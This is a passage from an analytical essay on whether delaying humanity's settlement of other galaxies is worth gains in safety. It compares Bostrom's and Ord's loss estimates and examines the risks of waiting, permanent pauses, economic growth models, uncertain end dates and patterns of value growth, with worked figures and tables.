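The two rates differ by a factor of five because Bostrom and Ord count different losses. Bostrom starts from the lifespan of galaxies and counts the years lost to delay, while Ord counts the galaxies that move out of reach. If Bostrom had used the 10 trillion years for which red dwarfs burn, one percent would have been 100 billion years, by which time much of the supercluster he considers would be out of reach. When stars last that long, losing galaxies matters more than losing years, so Ord's rate is the better guide. His 50 million years is also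 consistent with Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million".

They also differ, to a lesser extent, in how they measure a gain. Bostrom's percentage point is an absolute change in risk, while Ord's one part in 5 billion is relative to the present chance of success. If that chance is 50%, raising it to 51% adds one percentage point but makes the expected value of the future 2% larger, which at Ord's rate would offset a delay of 100 million years.

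To write this as a formula, let p be the chance of success without a pause and g the amount that a pause of D years adds to it. Leaving at once has an expected value of pV, where V is the value of a successful future. Pausing first has an expected value of about

(p + g)(1 − D / 5.5 billion)V

The pause is therefore worthwhile if g/p exceeds roughly D/5.5 billion. The table gives the smallest gain that would justify pauses of various lengths for a civilisation already likely to succeed.

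| Length of pause | Gain needed at Bostrom's rate | Gain needed at Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 5 billion |
| 10 years | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

If ten years of safety work cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, the chance of success would rise from 90% to 91%, and the expected value of the future would rise by about 1.1%. The delay would put one in 550 million of the reachable galaxies out of reach, so the gain would be about 6 million times the loss. If the same work took a thousand years, the gain would still be about 60,000 times the loss.

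Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about whether settlement happens than about when. But these calculations include only the galaxies lost to a pause, which also causes other, much larger losses.

### Danger during the wait

A civilisation waiting on one planet can still be destroyed there. If the risk of this is h per year, the chance of surviving a pause of D years is (1 − h)^D, and the expected loss, as a share of everything, is about hD when hD is small. At a risk of one in a million per year, the expected loss is one part in 100,000 for a ten-year pause and one part in 1,000 for a thousand-year pause.

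A one-in-a-million yearly risk of catastrophe is 5,500 times the share of galaxies lost in a year of delay. The two would be equal only if the yearly risk were one in 5.5 billion. A species with a risk that low would last 5.5 billion years on average, longer than the Earth has existed.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how high the natural part of this risk could be from the fact that our species has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be only about one in a million, so they treat higher rates as ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be one in ten, which makes higher rates unlikely but not impossible. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo* about 2 million years ago, the same one-in-ten standard gives a limit of 1 in 870,000.

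Only survivors can do this calculation, so extinction may be common and we may just be lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this possibility with models in which a species must first develop the ability to study its own past. When that ability arises by chance in a single step, the limits on extinction risk rise by less than a factor of two, however rarely the step occurs. If extinction were common, the few species that lived long enough to study their past would mostly have developed the ability very early, and their history would be short, unlike ours. They found severe bias only in models that make early development almost impossible, for instance by requiring a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years, and they consider those models implausible.

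These figures are upper limits, so the true natural risk may be lower. They also exclude dangers that people create, such as nuclear war, because our ancestors' survival is no evidence about threats they never faced. Estimates of these dangers rest on little more than expert judgement. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) quotes an estimate from Ord's book *The Precipice* that engineered pandemics carry a 1 in 30 risk of existential catastrophe this century. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1 in 3,000 a year, or nearly 2 million times the share of reachable galaxies lost each year. If the danger continued at that level, the expected loss would be about 0.3% of everything over a ten-year pause and 29% over a thousand-year pause.

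The longest pause that a 1% gain in the chance of success can justify therefore depends almost entirely on how dangerous it is to wait.

| Cost of waiting | Longest pause that a 1% gain would justify |
|---|---|
| Lost galaxies only | 55 million years |
| Natural risk of 1 in 870,000 a year | about 8,700 years |
| Engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 a century | about 30 years |

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years therefore holds only if nothing threatens the civilisation while it waits. Even if its risk of destruction were only one in a million each year, its chance of surviving 10 million years would be about 1 in 22,000.

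Defenders of a pause can reply that much of the danger does not build up with time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished *state risks*, which come from being in a certain condition, from *step risks*, which come from moving to a new one. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *State vs. step risk*, a state risk grows with the time spent in the state, while a step risk generally does not depend on how long the transition takes.

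Suppose hikers are camped under a cliff, and their only way out is an old rope bridge. Rocks fall now and then, so each extra night in the camp adds some risk. The bridge is dangerous only while they are crossing it, and they will cross it once however long they wait. If they spend a week repairing it, they face seven more nights of risk from falling rocks but have a safer crossing. Whether this is wise depends on how often rocks fall and how much the repairs help.

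Waiting is fairly safe if most of the danger ahead comes from particular transitions (step risks) rather than from the passage of time (state risks). *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that he considers the state risks of waiting low compared with the step risk from AI. But a long wait may also bring new step risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* considers the argument that a civilisation that built superintelligent AI early would face only the risk from AI, while one that built it late might face several other dangerous technologies before facing AI as well. However, hurrying would leave less time to make AI safe, which could cancel the benefit or even raise the total risk. A third option is to hold back the dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones.

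*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a model by Binder (2021) in which the best time to stop waiting is when further safety work raises the chance of success at the same rate as background danger lowers it.

Suppose that using a new technology today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and that other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. Another year of research is worthwhile until the technology's risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes 29 years. Waiting that long raises the overall chance of success from 80% to about 96%, even after counting the nearly 3% risk from the wait itself.

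If lost galaxies were the only downside of waiting in this example, the best pause would last about 176 years. By then, so little risk would remain that another year of research would improve the chance of success by less than one in 5.5 billion. A steady rate of progress in safety would therefore never justify waiting millions of years, even though waiting loses so little.

### A pause that never ends

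A pause might also become permanent. A civilisation that never resumed expanding would have suffered an existential catastrophe, even if everyone kept living comfortably on Earth.

We can work out how likely this must be to cancel the benefit of pausing. Let r be the risk of catastrophe without a pause, s the lower risk after a successful one, and q the chance that the pause never ends. Without the pause, the chance of success is 1 − r. With it, the chance is (1 − q)(1 − s). The two are equal when

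q = (r − s) / (1 − s)

| Risk without a pause | Risk after a pause | Chance of a permanent halt that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |

A pause that halves a large risk is worthwhile even if it has a fair chance of becoming permanent, but a small gain in safety doesn't justify taking that chance. At Ord's rate, lowering the risk by one in 500 million would justify a ten-year pause. But this holds only if the chance of the pause becoming permanent is well below one in 500 million, which no government could honestly promise.

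The figures in the table are for a permanent halt that loses all of the attainable value. A ban on one technology might lose less, because it could leave other routes into space open or allow a smaller future. If a halt lost only half of the attainable value, the civilisation could accept twice the chance of a permanent halt.

The chance that a pause becomes permanent depends on how it is set up. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard superintelligent AI as almost certain doom, have proposed a treaty of unlimited duration against it, yet seem to want people to build it eventually. He warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". His paper concerns the interests of people alive today, which a later section covers, and leaves those of all future generations to other work.

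A treaty with no end date need not last for ever, because a later generation could repeal it. A civilisation that stopped expanding for 100,000 years and then resumed would lose only about one in 55,000 of the reachable galaxies to the delay itself. The greater danger is that it would not survive that long. At the limit of 1 in 870,000 a year for natural risks, the chance of extinction over 100,000 years is about 11%. At the rate quoted above for engineered pandemics, the civilisation would have practically no chance of surviving. Even a temporary halt can therefore lose nearly everything, unless the civilisation uses the time to make itself much safer.

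A civilisation could also drift into such a halt by putting off its departure one year at a time. Agreeing in advance on what would end the pause would help. One candidate is Binder's rule, under which the pause ends when another year of safety work is likely to gain less than another year of danger takes away. The rule requires estimates of both quantities, and people who disagree about the pause would probably dispute those too.

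### Growth as a way out of danger

A pause that slows economic growth might prolong the most dangerous period in history. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. If we plot that risk against time, the area under the curve is the cumulative risk X, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X).

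Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology. A dangerous stage that lasts 100 years and carries a risk of 0.2% a year adds 0.2 to X, so the chance of getting through it is about 82%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and adds only 0.1, and the chance rises to 90%. The yearly risk may climb more steeply, but the civilisation faces it for less time.

In this model, survival is possible only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, however fast the economy grows. If it does, faster growth brings safety sooner. Permanent stagnation also makes catastrophe certain, because some risk remains every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to the technology of 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to relive the nuclear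 standoffs of the past century, and if this were repeated enough times, one of them would presumably end in disaster.

The model gives no reason to expect risk to fall, but adding the effect of rising wealth provides one. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to give up more for safety. The yearly risk can then rise and later fall as technology advances, even if each new technology is dangerous in itself.

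In one numerical example, today's risk is 0.1% a year, technology grows at 2% a year, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden leap forward equal to ten years of growth raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, a relative increase of just over 1%. Setting out ten years earlier would save only one in 550 million of the reachable galaxies, so the effect on survival is about 6 million times as important. A ten-year standstill adds ten years of risk at 0.1% a year and lowers the chance of survival from 65% to about 64.4%, so such a pause would be worthwhile only if it improved safety by more than this.

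The argument is much stronger against slowing all technology than against pausing one dangerous part of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down research in general. They also say their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since one benefit of growth in their model is that strict regulation arrives sooner.

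Growth can be harmful if safety takes time that money cannot shorten. In one example, yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that is inversely proportional to the square of elapsed time. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of time, the total risk stays finite and the civilisation may survive. If technology grows slightly faster than in proportion to time, the total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Advocates of a pause could argue that research on controlling a new technology is like this, because it needs years of experience whatever the budget.

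Step risks, which come with each new invention, also weaken the case for growth. If each invention carries a fixed risk, inventing faster only brings the same dangers forward, and stopping before the most dangerous inventions would be safer than reaching them at any speed. If working on several inventions at once makes each one riskier, speed can increase the total risk. Growth is still more likely to reduce risk if governments respond sensibly, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise that real policy may be far from sensible. They think a slowdown would reduce total risk only if policy failed badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefit of reaching safety sooner.

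A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* worries instead that if risk is low now but would rise to a very high peak with further growth, stagnation might be better. The model partly supports this. A civilisation that stagnates at a low level of risk still ends in catastrophe, but it may last a very long time first. Stagnation could be a reasonable choice for someone who mainly wants the next ten thousand years to go well, but not for someone who hopes to settle billions of galaxies.

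Other economic work makes less hopeful assumptions. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), AI runs the world with no effort to limit existential risk, and faster growth raises the yearly risk of extinction. If extra consumption quickly loses its value to a planner, that planner should then accept very little risk, however fast the economy would grow. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) roughly estimates a 25% chance that experts are right about a coming dangerous period, a 50% chance that future science can still affect when it begins, and a 50% chance that science cannot also speed us to safety. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science increases the danger without offering a way out of it.

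In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. A slowdown would therefore reduce risk if growth is now above that rate and increase it if growth is below, and nobody knows which is the case. Either way, the change in risk probably matters far more than the loss of a few galaxies.

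### Three galaxies a year

All these comparisons use shares. Some people find that evasive, since a year's delay loses about three real galaxies.

Ord measures the loss from delay as a share of the whole because the gains from waiting are also shares of the whole. Safer technology makes every galaxy more likely to be settled, and a better society improves life in all of them. The comparison comes out the same in absolute numbers, since a 1% gain in the chance of success adds 175 million galaxies in expectation, while a year's delay loses three. The delay looks more important only if we count the loss in galaxies and the gain in percentages.

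The choice of measure does matter when a delay has a benefit that doesn't depend on how large the future is, such as preserving a landscape or a way of life. On Ord's lower estimate, three galaxies contain about 150 billion stars. At Bostrom's cautious figure of 10^10 people per star, they could hold more than 10^21 people at once. Someone who values the future by adding up lives can't dismiss that many people because they are a small share of the total.

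Commenters argued over such a case on *On Eating the Sun*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. The post predicts that advanced AI will take the Sun apart within 10,000 years to build and power computers. One commenter, baffled that people discussed this so casually, expected most of humanity to want to keep living on Earth in physical bodies. Another shared the horror but thought that leaving the Sun alone was horrifying too, because a two-year delay would lose 200 galaxies containing 80 trillion stars.

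The commenter put the loss at 0.00000004% of the universe, which agrees with Ord's rate for two years, but the commenter's figure of 200 galaxies does not. That share of Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies is eight, or about six before he rounds up the total. Losing 200 would require 500 billion galaxies within reach. The observable universe would hold about 380 billion at the density Ord uses, so the commenter may have applied the percentage to the observable universe instead of the reachable part. The commenter's figure of 80 trillion stars is closer. The same share of Ord's 10^21 to 10^23 stars is between 400 billion and 40 trillion, so 80 trillion is twice his upper figure.

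Correcting the count is unlikely to settle the argument, since anyone troubled by losing 200 galaxies will probably be troubled by losing six. A third commenter questioned whether this counted as a loss at all, since nobody is using the galaxies and reaching them would take billions of years. The journey would actually take roughly 400 billion years. Its length doesn't make the galaxies less valuable if later years count as much as earlier ones, but it does make arrival less certain. A civilisation that might die out or lose interest along the way should therefore expect to lose fewer than three galaxies a year.

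It is also unclear whether sparing the Sun would cause any delay. One participant pointed out that a civilisation could get its materials from Alpha Centauri or from 0.1% of the Sun, and doubted that dismantling the rest centuries later would do much to help it reach distant galaxies.

A two-year delay loses a share of the reachable galaxies equivalent to about three deaths among the 8 billion people alive today. Three deaths are worth preventing if doing so harms no one else, but a health minister offered a plan to save three lives by reorganising every hospital in the world would first ask whether the upheaval might kill more than three. Similarly, almost any decision about when to leave for other galaxies will change the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 5 billion. Even someone who cares about every lost galaxy should find out whether hurrying would raise or lower that chance before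 deciding to hurry.

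## An end date that is near, or that moves

The exchange rates in the last section apply to a civilisation that lasts until the stars burn out, about 10 trillion years from now. If it lasted only a thousand years, it could lose a thousandth of its future to a one-year delay, and a pause for safety would need a much larger benefit to be worthwhile. If the end came a fixed time after departure, the civilisation might lose no time by starting late. Ord's chapter on humanity's trajectory has a simple model that covers all these cases.

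### Swapping one slice for another

In the model, v₀ is the value per year today, v_τ is the value per year just before the end, and τ is the number of years until then. Ord starts with the opposite of a delay, which he calls an advancement. Every later stage of history arrives D years early, so the curve of value per year slides D years to the left. He divides the area under the curve into three pieces:

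- A is the next D years, as they would have gone originally.
- B is the rest of the original future, up to the end date.
- C is an extra D years after the end date, with the value the civilisation would have achieved if it had lasted that long.

The original future consists of A and B. The advanced one skips A and, if the end date stays where it is, has time for C after B. The gain is therefore C − A. Value per year changes little over a short period, so A is close to a rectangle with width D and height v₀, and C is close to one with width D and height v_τ. This gives

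gain ≈ (v_τ − v₀) × D

If value per year changes by less than 5% a year, the estimate for each slice is accurate to within 5% for a shift of up to a year.

A delay reverses the sign of the effect. Like settlers' late arrival at a galaxy, it adds D years at the starting level, v₀, and removes the last D years, when the level is about v_τ. The loss is therefore about (v_τ − v₀) × D.

Suppose value per year is 1 unit today, soon climbs to 10, and stays there until a fixed end in 1,000 years. Delaying the climb by a year adds a year worth 1 at the start and removes a year worth 10 at the end. The loss is 9 units out of roughly 10,000, or 0.09%. If the same civilisation lasted a million years, the loss would still be 9 units, but out of roughly 10 million. The years in between still happen, only later, and without discounting, the delay doesn't reduce their value.

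The effect of a delay may also be temporary. If the late civilisation catches up with the original curve and then follows it, it loses time just before that point instead of at the end. A civilisation that leaves a year late but catches up within a century, while it is still small, loses very little. If it catches up only at its greatest extent, it loses a year at its peak. Ord classes the case in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* as this last kind, because an early start fills the available space sooner without changing when the stars fade.

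A lasting slowdown does much more harm than a single delay. If every stage of history takes 1% longer, the civilisation is about 10 years behind after 1,000 years and 10,000 years behind after a million. If the end date is fixed, the loss by Ord's formula is about 1% of τ multiplied by the gap between the final and the average value per year. If value rises steadily from almost nothing, the average is half the final level, and the loss is 1% of the future's total value, however long the future lasts. If value levels off early, the gap is small and so is the loss.

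### A fixed end, near or far

Suppose a civilisation reaches its full value per year on departure and keeps it until a fixed end date, and that life before departure is worth very little by comparison. If leaving without delay would give it τ years before the end, a one-year delay loses about 1/τ of the total value.

If the end is 1,000 years away, a one-year delay loses one part in 1,000 of the available time. If the end is a million years away, roughly the lifespan of a typical species according to Ord, the delay loses one part in a million. If the end is 10 trillion years away, the delay loses only one part in 10 trillion of the time, but the galaxies in the outer shell add a loss of one part in 5.5 billion, about 1,800 times as much.

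Losing the outer shell makes no difference in the two shorter futures. In a million years, even light covers less than half the distance to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. The galaxies that a one-year delay puts out of reach are about 400 billion years' travel away, so a civilisation that ended within a million years would not have reached them even without the delay.

A delay therefore loses a larger share of the future when the end is near. With 1,000 years left, a ten-year pause loses 1% of the future, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 1% of its present level. In the earlier example, ten years of safety work cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, which raises the chance of success by 1.1% of its present level, only slightly more than the pause loses. With a million years left, the gain from the same work would be about 1,100 times the loss.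 Ord makes a similar comparison for a million-year future. Gaining a year of progress matters about as much as raising the chance of near-term survival by one in a million, and he thinks raising the chance of survival is much easier.

### When the end moves too

If the end date moves, an advancement brings the end forward along with everything else. The civilisation skips A, goes through B and ends before C, so it loses about v₀ × D. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

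A delay is like playing an early track on an album twice. The listener still hears everything if the album plays to the end, but may miss the last track if somebody turns off the music at midnight.

If the end date moves with the delay, waiting D years adds D years at today's value and removes nothing later. This makes the future slightly better if life today is good on balance. Someone who thinks the suffering of farmed animals outweighs everything good in present human lives would count the extra years as a loss.

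But the expansion of space carries each distant galaxy out of reach on its own date, whatever stage the civilisation has reached. A civilisation that ended a trillion years after departure would lose no time by leaving a year late, but it would still lose about one in 5.5 billion of its galaxies. The extra year of present-day life would not really make up for that loss, since it is one year on one planet, compared with hundreds of billions of years in three galaxies.

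The table gives the share lost for each kind of end date, assuming that waiting is safe and ignoring the small value of life before departure.

| End of civilisation | 1-year delay | 1,000-year delay | Million-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 1,000 years from now | 0.1% | everything | everything |
| Fixed, 1 million years from now | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | everything |
| Fixed, 10 trillion years from now | 1 in 5.5 billion | 1 in 5.5 million | 1 in 5,500 |
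| Moving, 1,000 or 1 million years after departure | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Moving, 1 trillion years after departure | 1 in 5.5 billion | 1 in 5.5 million | 1 in 5,500 |

### Which endings would move

Ord's 2024 essay sorts the ways in which humanity might end into two lists.

| Fixed by outside events | Dependent on our own development |
|---|---|
| The Sun, or some other outside support, gives out | Bad features such as bureaucracy or decadence build up |
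| A natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact or the eruption of a supervolcano | Resources run out too early |
| | A catastrophe of our own making, such as nuclear war |

If the end comes from the first list, bringing all progress forward by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with a year at the final quality, which may be much higher. If it comes from the second, faster progress just brings the end closer. Ord concludes that the value of faster progress depends on which list applies, but he does not say which is more likely. He stresses that he is not calling progress bad. He objects that the usual case for progress relies on how much it has improved people's lives so far, and no amount of such evidence can show whether it also shortens the future.

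He suspects that economists have overlooked the problem because their models often have no end date. When an endless curve is shifted to the left, there is always more curve to follow, so no piece ever goes missing at the end. He finds this uncomfortably like a Ponzi scheme, in which each year's benefit comes from the year after and nobody ever bears the loss.

Most of the events on the first list would not threaten a civilisation that had already spread between galaxies. An asteroid can end life on a planet, and the death of the Sun can end a civilisation that stays in the solar system, but neither would much harm settlers a billion light years away. The only outside event on Ord's list that would still threaten them is the burning out of all the stars, which is so distant that a year's delay would lose them almost nothing. A near, fixed end is a realistic worry mainly for a civilisation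 that has not yet left its solar system.

The effect of a delay also depends on what is delayed. Ord's model shifts all of history together, but a ban on interstellar travel might hold back only the spacecraft. Suppose that in 1,000 years somebody will invent a device that destroys civilisation everywhere. If all research stops for a year, the device arrives a year later and the settlers lose no time. But if only the spacecraft wait a year, the device arrives on its original date and the settlers lose a thousandth of their future. An ending on Ord's second list can therefore act like a fixed one when only departure is delayed.

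Some self-made dangers don't depend on further progress either. A war with existing nuclear weapons could break out in a year when nobody invents anything. Ord deals with such cases through the yearly risk of extinction. If the end date is fixed, a delay doesn't change the chance of surviving to any given date, but if the end date moves, a year's delay shifts all those chances a year later, as if the extra year carried no risk. In a third case, the later risks shift but the extra year has its own risk, which is the danger of waiting described in the last section. Ord also suggests splitting the total risk into a part that depends on the date and a part that depends on progress, and shifting only the second. Even this may be too simple, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the pace of progress can change the total risk as well as its timing.

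We don't need to know which kind of end is more likely to judge whether a delay is bad on balance. If p is the chance that the end is fixed, the expected loss is

(p × v_τ − v₀) × D

The delay is harmful when p is greater than v₀/v_τ. In Ord's example, the final years are 10 times as good as the present ones, so delay is harmful if the chance of a fixed end exceeds 10%. If settled galaxies made the final years a billion times as valuable, the threshold would be one in a billion. For anyone who values population size, a late departure is therefore almost certainly a loss in expectation. The loss can still be very small, since the share lost is about p × D/τ, plus any galaxies that drop out of reach.

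### When nobody knows the date

In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a comment on Ord's chapter, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that humanity will probably either die out within the next thousand years or survive for billions. Such uncertainty makes it hard to say what share a delay loses.

Take even odds of a fixed end in 10,000 years or in 10 trillion years, with the same constant value per year in both cases. If we measure value in years at that constant level, a one-year delay has these effects:

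| | End in 10,000 years | End in 10 trillion years |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | 10,000 | 10 trillion |
| Loss | 1 | about 1,800, nearly all from the outer shell |
| Share lost | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5.5 billion |

One way to combine the columns is to average the two shares, which gives about one in 20,000. Another is to divide the expected loss, about 900, by the expected total, about 5 trillion, which gives one in 5.5 billion. The first answer is about 275,000 times as large as the second. If we left out the outer shell, the expected loss would be 1 and the second answer would be one in 5 trillion, making the first answer 250 million times as large.

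The gap arises because an average of shares gives a share of a small total the same weight as a share of a huge one. Suppose a bank charges a customer £10 on each of two accounts, one holding £100 and the other £100 million. The fee takes 10% of the first account and almost 0% of the second, so the average share is about 5%, even though the customer has lost only £20 out of more than £100 million.

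Only one of the two futures will happen, whereas both bank accounts exist, so it makes sense to ask what fraction of its own future a civilisation should expect to lose. The answer is one in 20,000. This figure might interest somebody who cares how fully a civilisation uses whatever time it has, and who regards a short history and a long one as equally important. But it is the wrong number for weighing a delay against a gain in safety if the aim is to achieve as much as possible in expectation.

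Suppose a one-year pause would increase the chance of success by one part in a million. In the short future, the better odds gain a hundredth of a year and the delay loses a whole year, so the pause does more harm than good. In the long future, the pause gains 10 million years and loses about 1,800. Before anyone knows which future is coming, the expected gain is about 5 million years and the expected loss is about 900, so the pause is worthwhile. Averaging the shares lost in the two futures would lead us to reject it, because the average is one in 20,000, which is more than one in a million. Dividing the expected loss by the expected total gives a share far below one in a million, which correctly favours the pause.

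Health economists face the same choice when they estimate the cost-effectiveness of a treatment whose effects are uncertain. In *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, Stinnett and Paltiel (1997) found that the ratio of the averages follows from the foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis, while the average of the possible ratios is inconsistent and can lead to wasteful choices.

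The forum post *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* gives the example of a $10,000 programme that is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. It saves 100 lives on average, at $100 each. Averaging the three possible costs per life instead gives about $3,400, because one of them is $10,000. Averaging lives per dollar gives $100 per life again. An average of ratios can therefore change greatly when we invert the ratios, whereas a ratio of averages gives the same answer either way.

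Commenters on the post pointed out an exception. If the cost of saving a life is uncertain but the budget is fixed, the average number of lives saved per dollar is the right figure, because the budget saves more lives when each one costs less. Averaging works here because the denominator, the budget, is the same in every case. The exception doesn't apply to a delay, where the denominator is the value of the whole future, which is a billion times larger in one case than in the other.

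A long future dominates the expected total even when it is unlikely. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) make this point about the number of future people in *The case for strong longtermism*. A 50% chance that no one else will be born only halves the expected number, whereas, on their figures, a 0.01% chance that biological humans will fill the Milky Way adds at least 10^32 people to it. The next table applies the same reasoning to a one-year delay, with the end in either 10,000 or 10 trillion years.

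| Chance of the longer future | Average of the two shares | Expected loss divided by expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5.5 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5.2 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 850 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Someone who is 99% sure that civilisation will end within 10,000 years should therefore still treat a year's delay as a loss of about one in 5 billion. The lower rows are harder to accept, because at odds of one in a million the decision rests almost wholly on a future that will almost certainly not happen. Greaves and MacAskill take seriously the objection that their argument may depend on tiny chances of enormous benefits. A person who ignores such chances would consider only the short future and put the loss at one in 10,000. The objection is weak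 when the chance of a long future is 50%, or even 1%, since people insuring a house normally ignore only chances far smaller than that.

The answer also depends on how probability is spread between the extremes. Suppose civilisation is certain to last 1,000 years, and beyond that its chance of surviving to a given date falls to a tenth each time the date is ten times further off. Each tenfold step then adds about 2,300 years to the expected length of the future. With a limit at 10 trillion years, the expected length is only about 24,000 years, and a one-year delay loses one part in 24,000 if value per year is constant. Without a limit, the steps never end, so the expected length is infinite even though civilisation is certain to end eventually. Any finite loss would then be a zero share of the total. Ord notes that his model would face this difficulty if it included uncertainty, and he hopes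 to resolve some of it with hyperreal numbers, a system that includes infinite quantities of different sizes.

The figure of one in 24,000 is high because the longest futures are very unlikely and each of their years is worth no more than a year in a short future. If value per year grew as settlers spread, the longest futures would count for much more.

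## Value per year that stays constant, grows or levels off

When the end date is fixed, a delay removes the last years of the future, so the share lost depends on how much those years are worth compared with the rest. If value per year is already at its permanent level, the delay loses nothing, because each extra year on Earth is worth as much as the year among the galaxies that it replaces. If value begins at departure and then stays constant for τ years, a delay of D years loses D/τ of the total. If value per year grows after departure, the last years are worth the most, so the delay loses a larger share.

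### Growth as settlers spread

Suppose a bakery must close for good on a fixed date, 100 days after its planned opening. It serves one customer on the first day and one more each day than the day before, so it serves 5,050 in all. If it opens a day late, it still starts with one customer but closes before the day with 100, so it loses 1% of its time and almost 2% of its customers.

More generally, let value per year grow as the n-th power of the time since departure. The total over τ years is then proportional to τ^(n+1). A civilisation that leaves D years late has only τ − D years, so the share lost is

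1 − (1 − D/τ)^(n+1) ≈ (n + 1) × D/τ

Constant value is the case n = 0, and the bakery is the case n = 1. Settlers who spread in every direction at a steady speed occupy a sphere, so the number of galaxies they hold grows as the cube of time. If each galaxy adds the same value every year, then n = 3 and the share lost is 4D/τ, because the last year is worth four times the average year.

Suppose settlers travel outward at half the speed of light until a fixed end date a billion years from now. If we ignore the expansion of space, which stretches distances by less than a tenth in that time, they finish with a sphere 500 million light years in radius, containing about 470,000 galaxies. Over the whole period they get about 1.2 × 10^14 galaxy-years of use. A one-year delay loses them the final year in all 470,000 galaxies, which is one part in 250 million of the total. A thousand-year delay loses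 one part in 250,000, and a million-year delay loses 0.4%.

Ord notes that cubic growth assumes each new place supplies a continuing stream of value. If each place instead supplies a fixed stock of materials or energy, only newly reached galaxies add value, and the number reached each year grows as the square of time. The share lost is then 3D/τ.

Neither formula works for a future of 10 trillion years, because the universe's accelerating expansion stops the settlers' territory from growing after about 100 billion years. Value per year then levels off. It is slightly lower for the late civilisation, which never reaches the outer shell, and the share lost is again one in 5.5 billion.

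### Growth by a fixed percentage

Suppose instead that value per year grows by 2% every year until the end. A civilisation that starts a year late reaches each level of value a year late, so every later moment is worth about 2% less than it would have been. The delay therefore loses about 2% of all future value, whether the end is 500 years away or a billion. Ord compares gaining a year to what he calls an enhancement, which makes every future moment better by the same percentage.

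With this kind of growth, a delay loses a fraction of the future's value, as a risk of extinction does. The ten years of safety work in the earlier examples raised the expected value of the future by 1.1%, but here a ten-year delay would lose 18% of it, so the advice about pauses is reversed.

Growth has this effect only if it lasts until the end. If value grows by 2% a year for 1,000 years and then stays level for the rest of a billion years, a one-year delay loses one year of value at the final level, about a billionth of the total. The table compares these cases, with the end fixed at a billion years from now.

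| Value per year | 1-year delay | 1,000-year delay | Million-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, already at today's level | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Constant, beginning at departure | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% |
| Grows in proportion to time | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 500,000 | 0.2% |
| Grows as the cube of time | 1 in 250 million | 1 in 250,000 | 0.4% |
| Grows 2% a year for 1,000 years, then constant | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% |
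| Grows 2% a year to the end | 2% | all but 1 part in 400 million | practically everything |

The last row also applies only if the delay holds back growth itself. If the delay affects only spacecraft launches, and value at home keeps growing on schedule, the loss may be far smaller.

### Whether such growth could last

There is a strong case that growth of 2% a year, familiar from modern economies, can't continue for even 10,000 years. In his essay *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that after 8,200 years at this rate the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The Milky Way has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each one would have to support several economies as large as today's, and even light crosses only a small part of the galaxy in that time.

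Energy use would reach its limits sooner. According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, if energy use grew 2% a year, the Earth's surface would be hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the source of the energy, and within 2,500 years we would need the output of every star in the Milky Way. The 2,500-year figure fits growth of 2.3%, the rate Karnofsky quotes for it. At 2%, starting from the 12 trillion watts that Ord gives for humanity today, reaching that output would take about 2,850 years.

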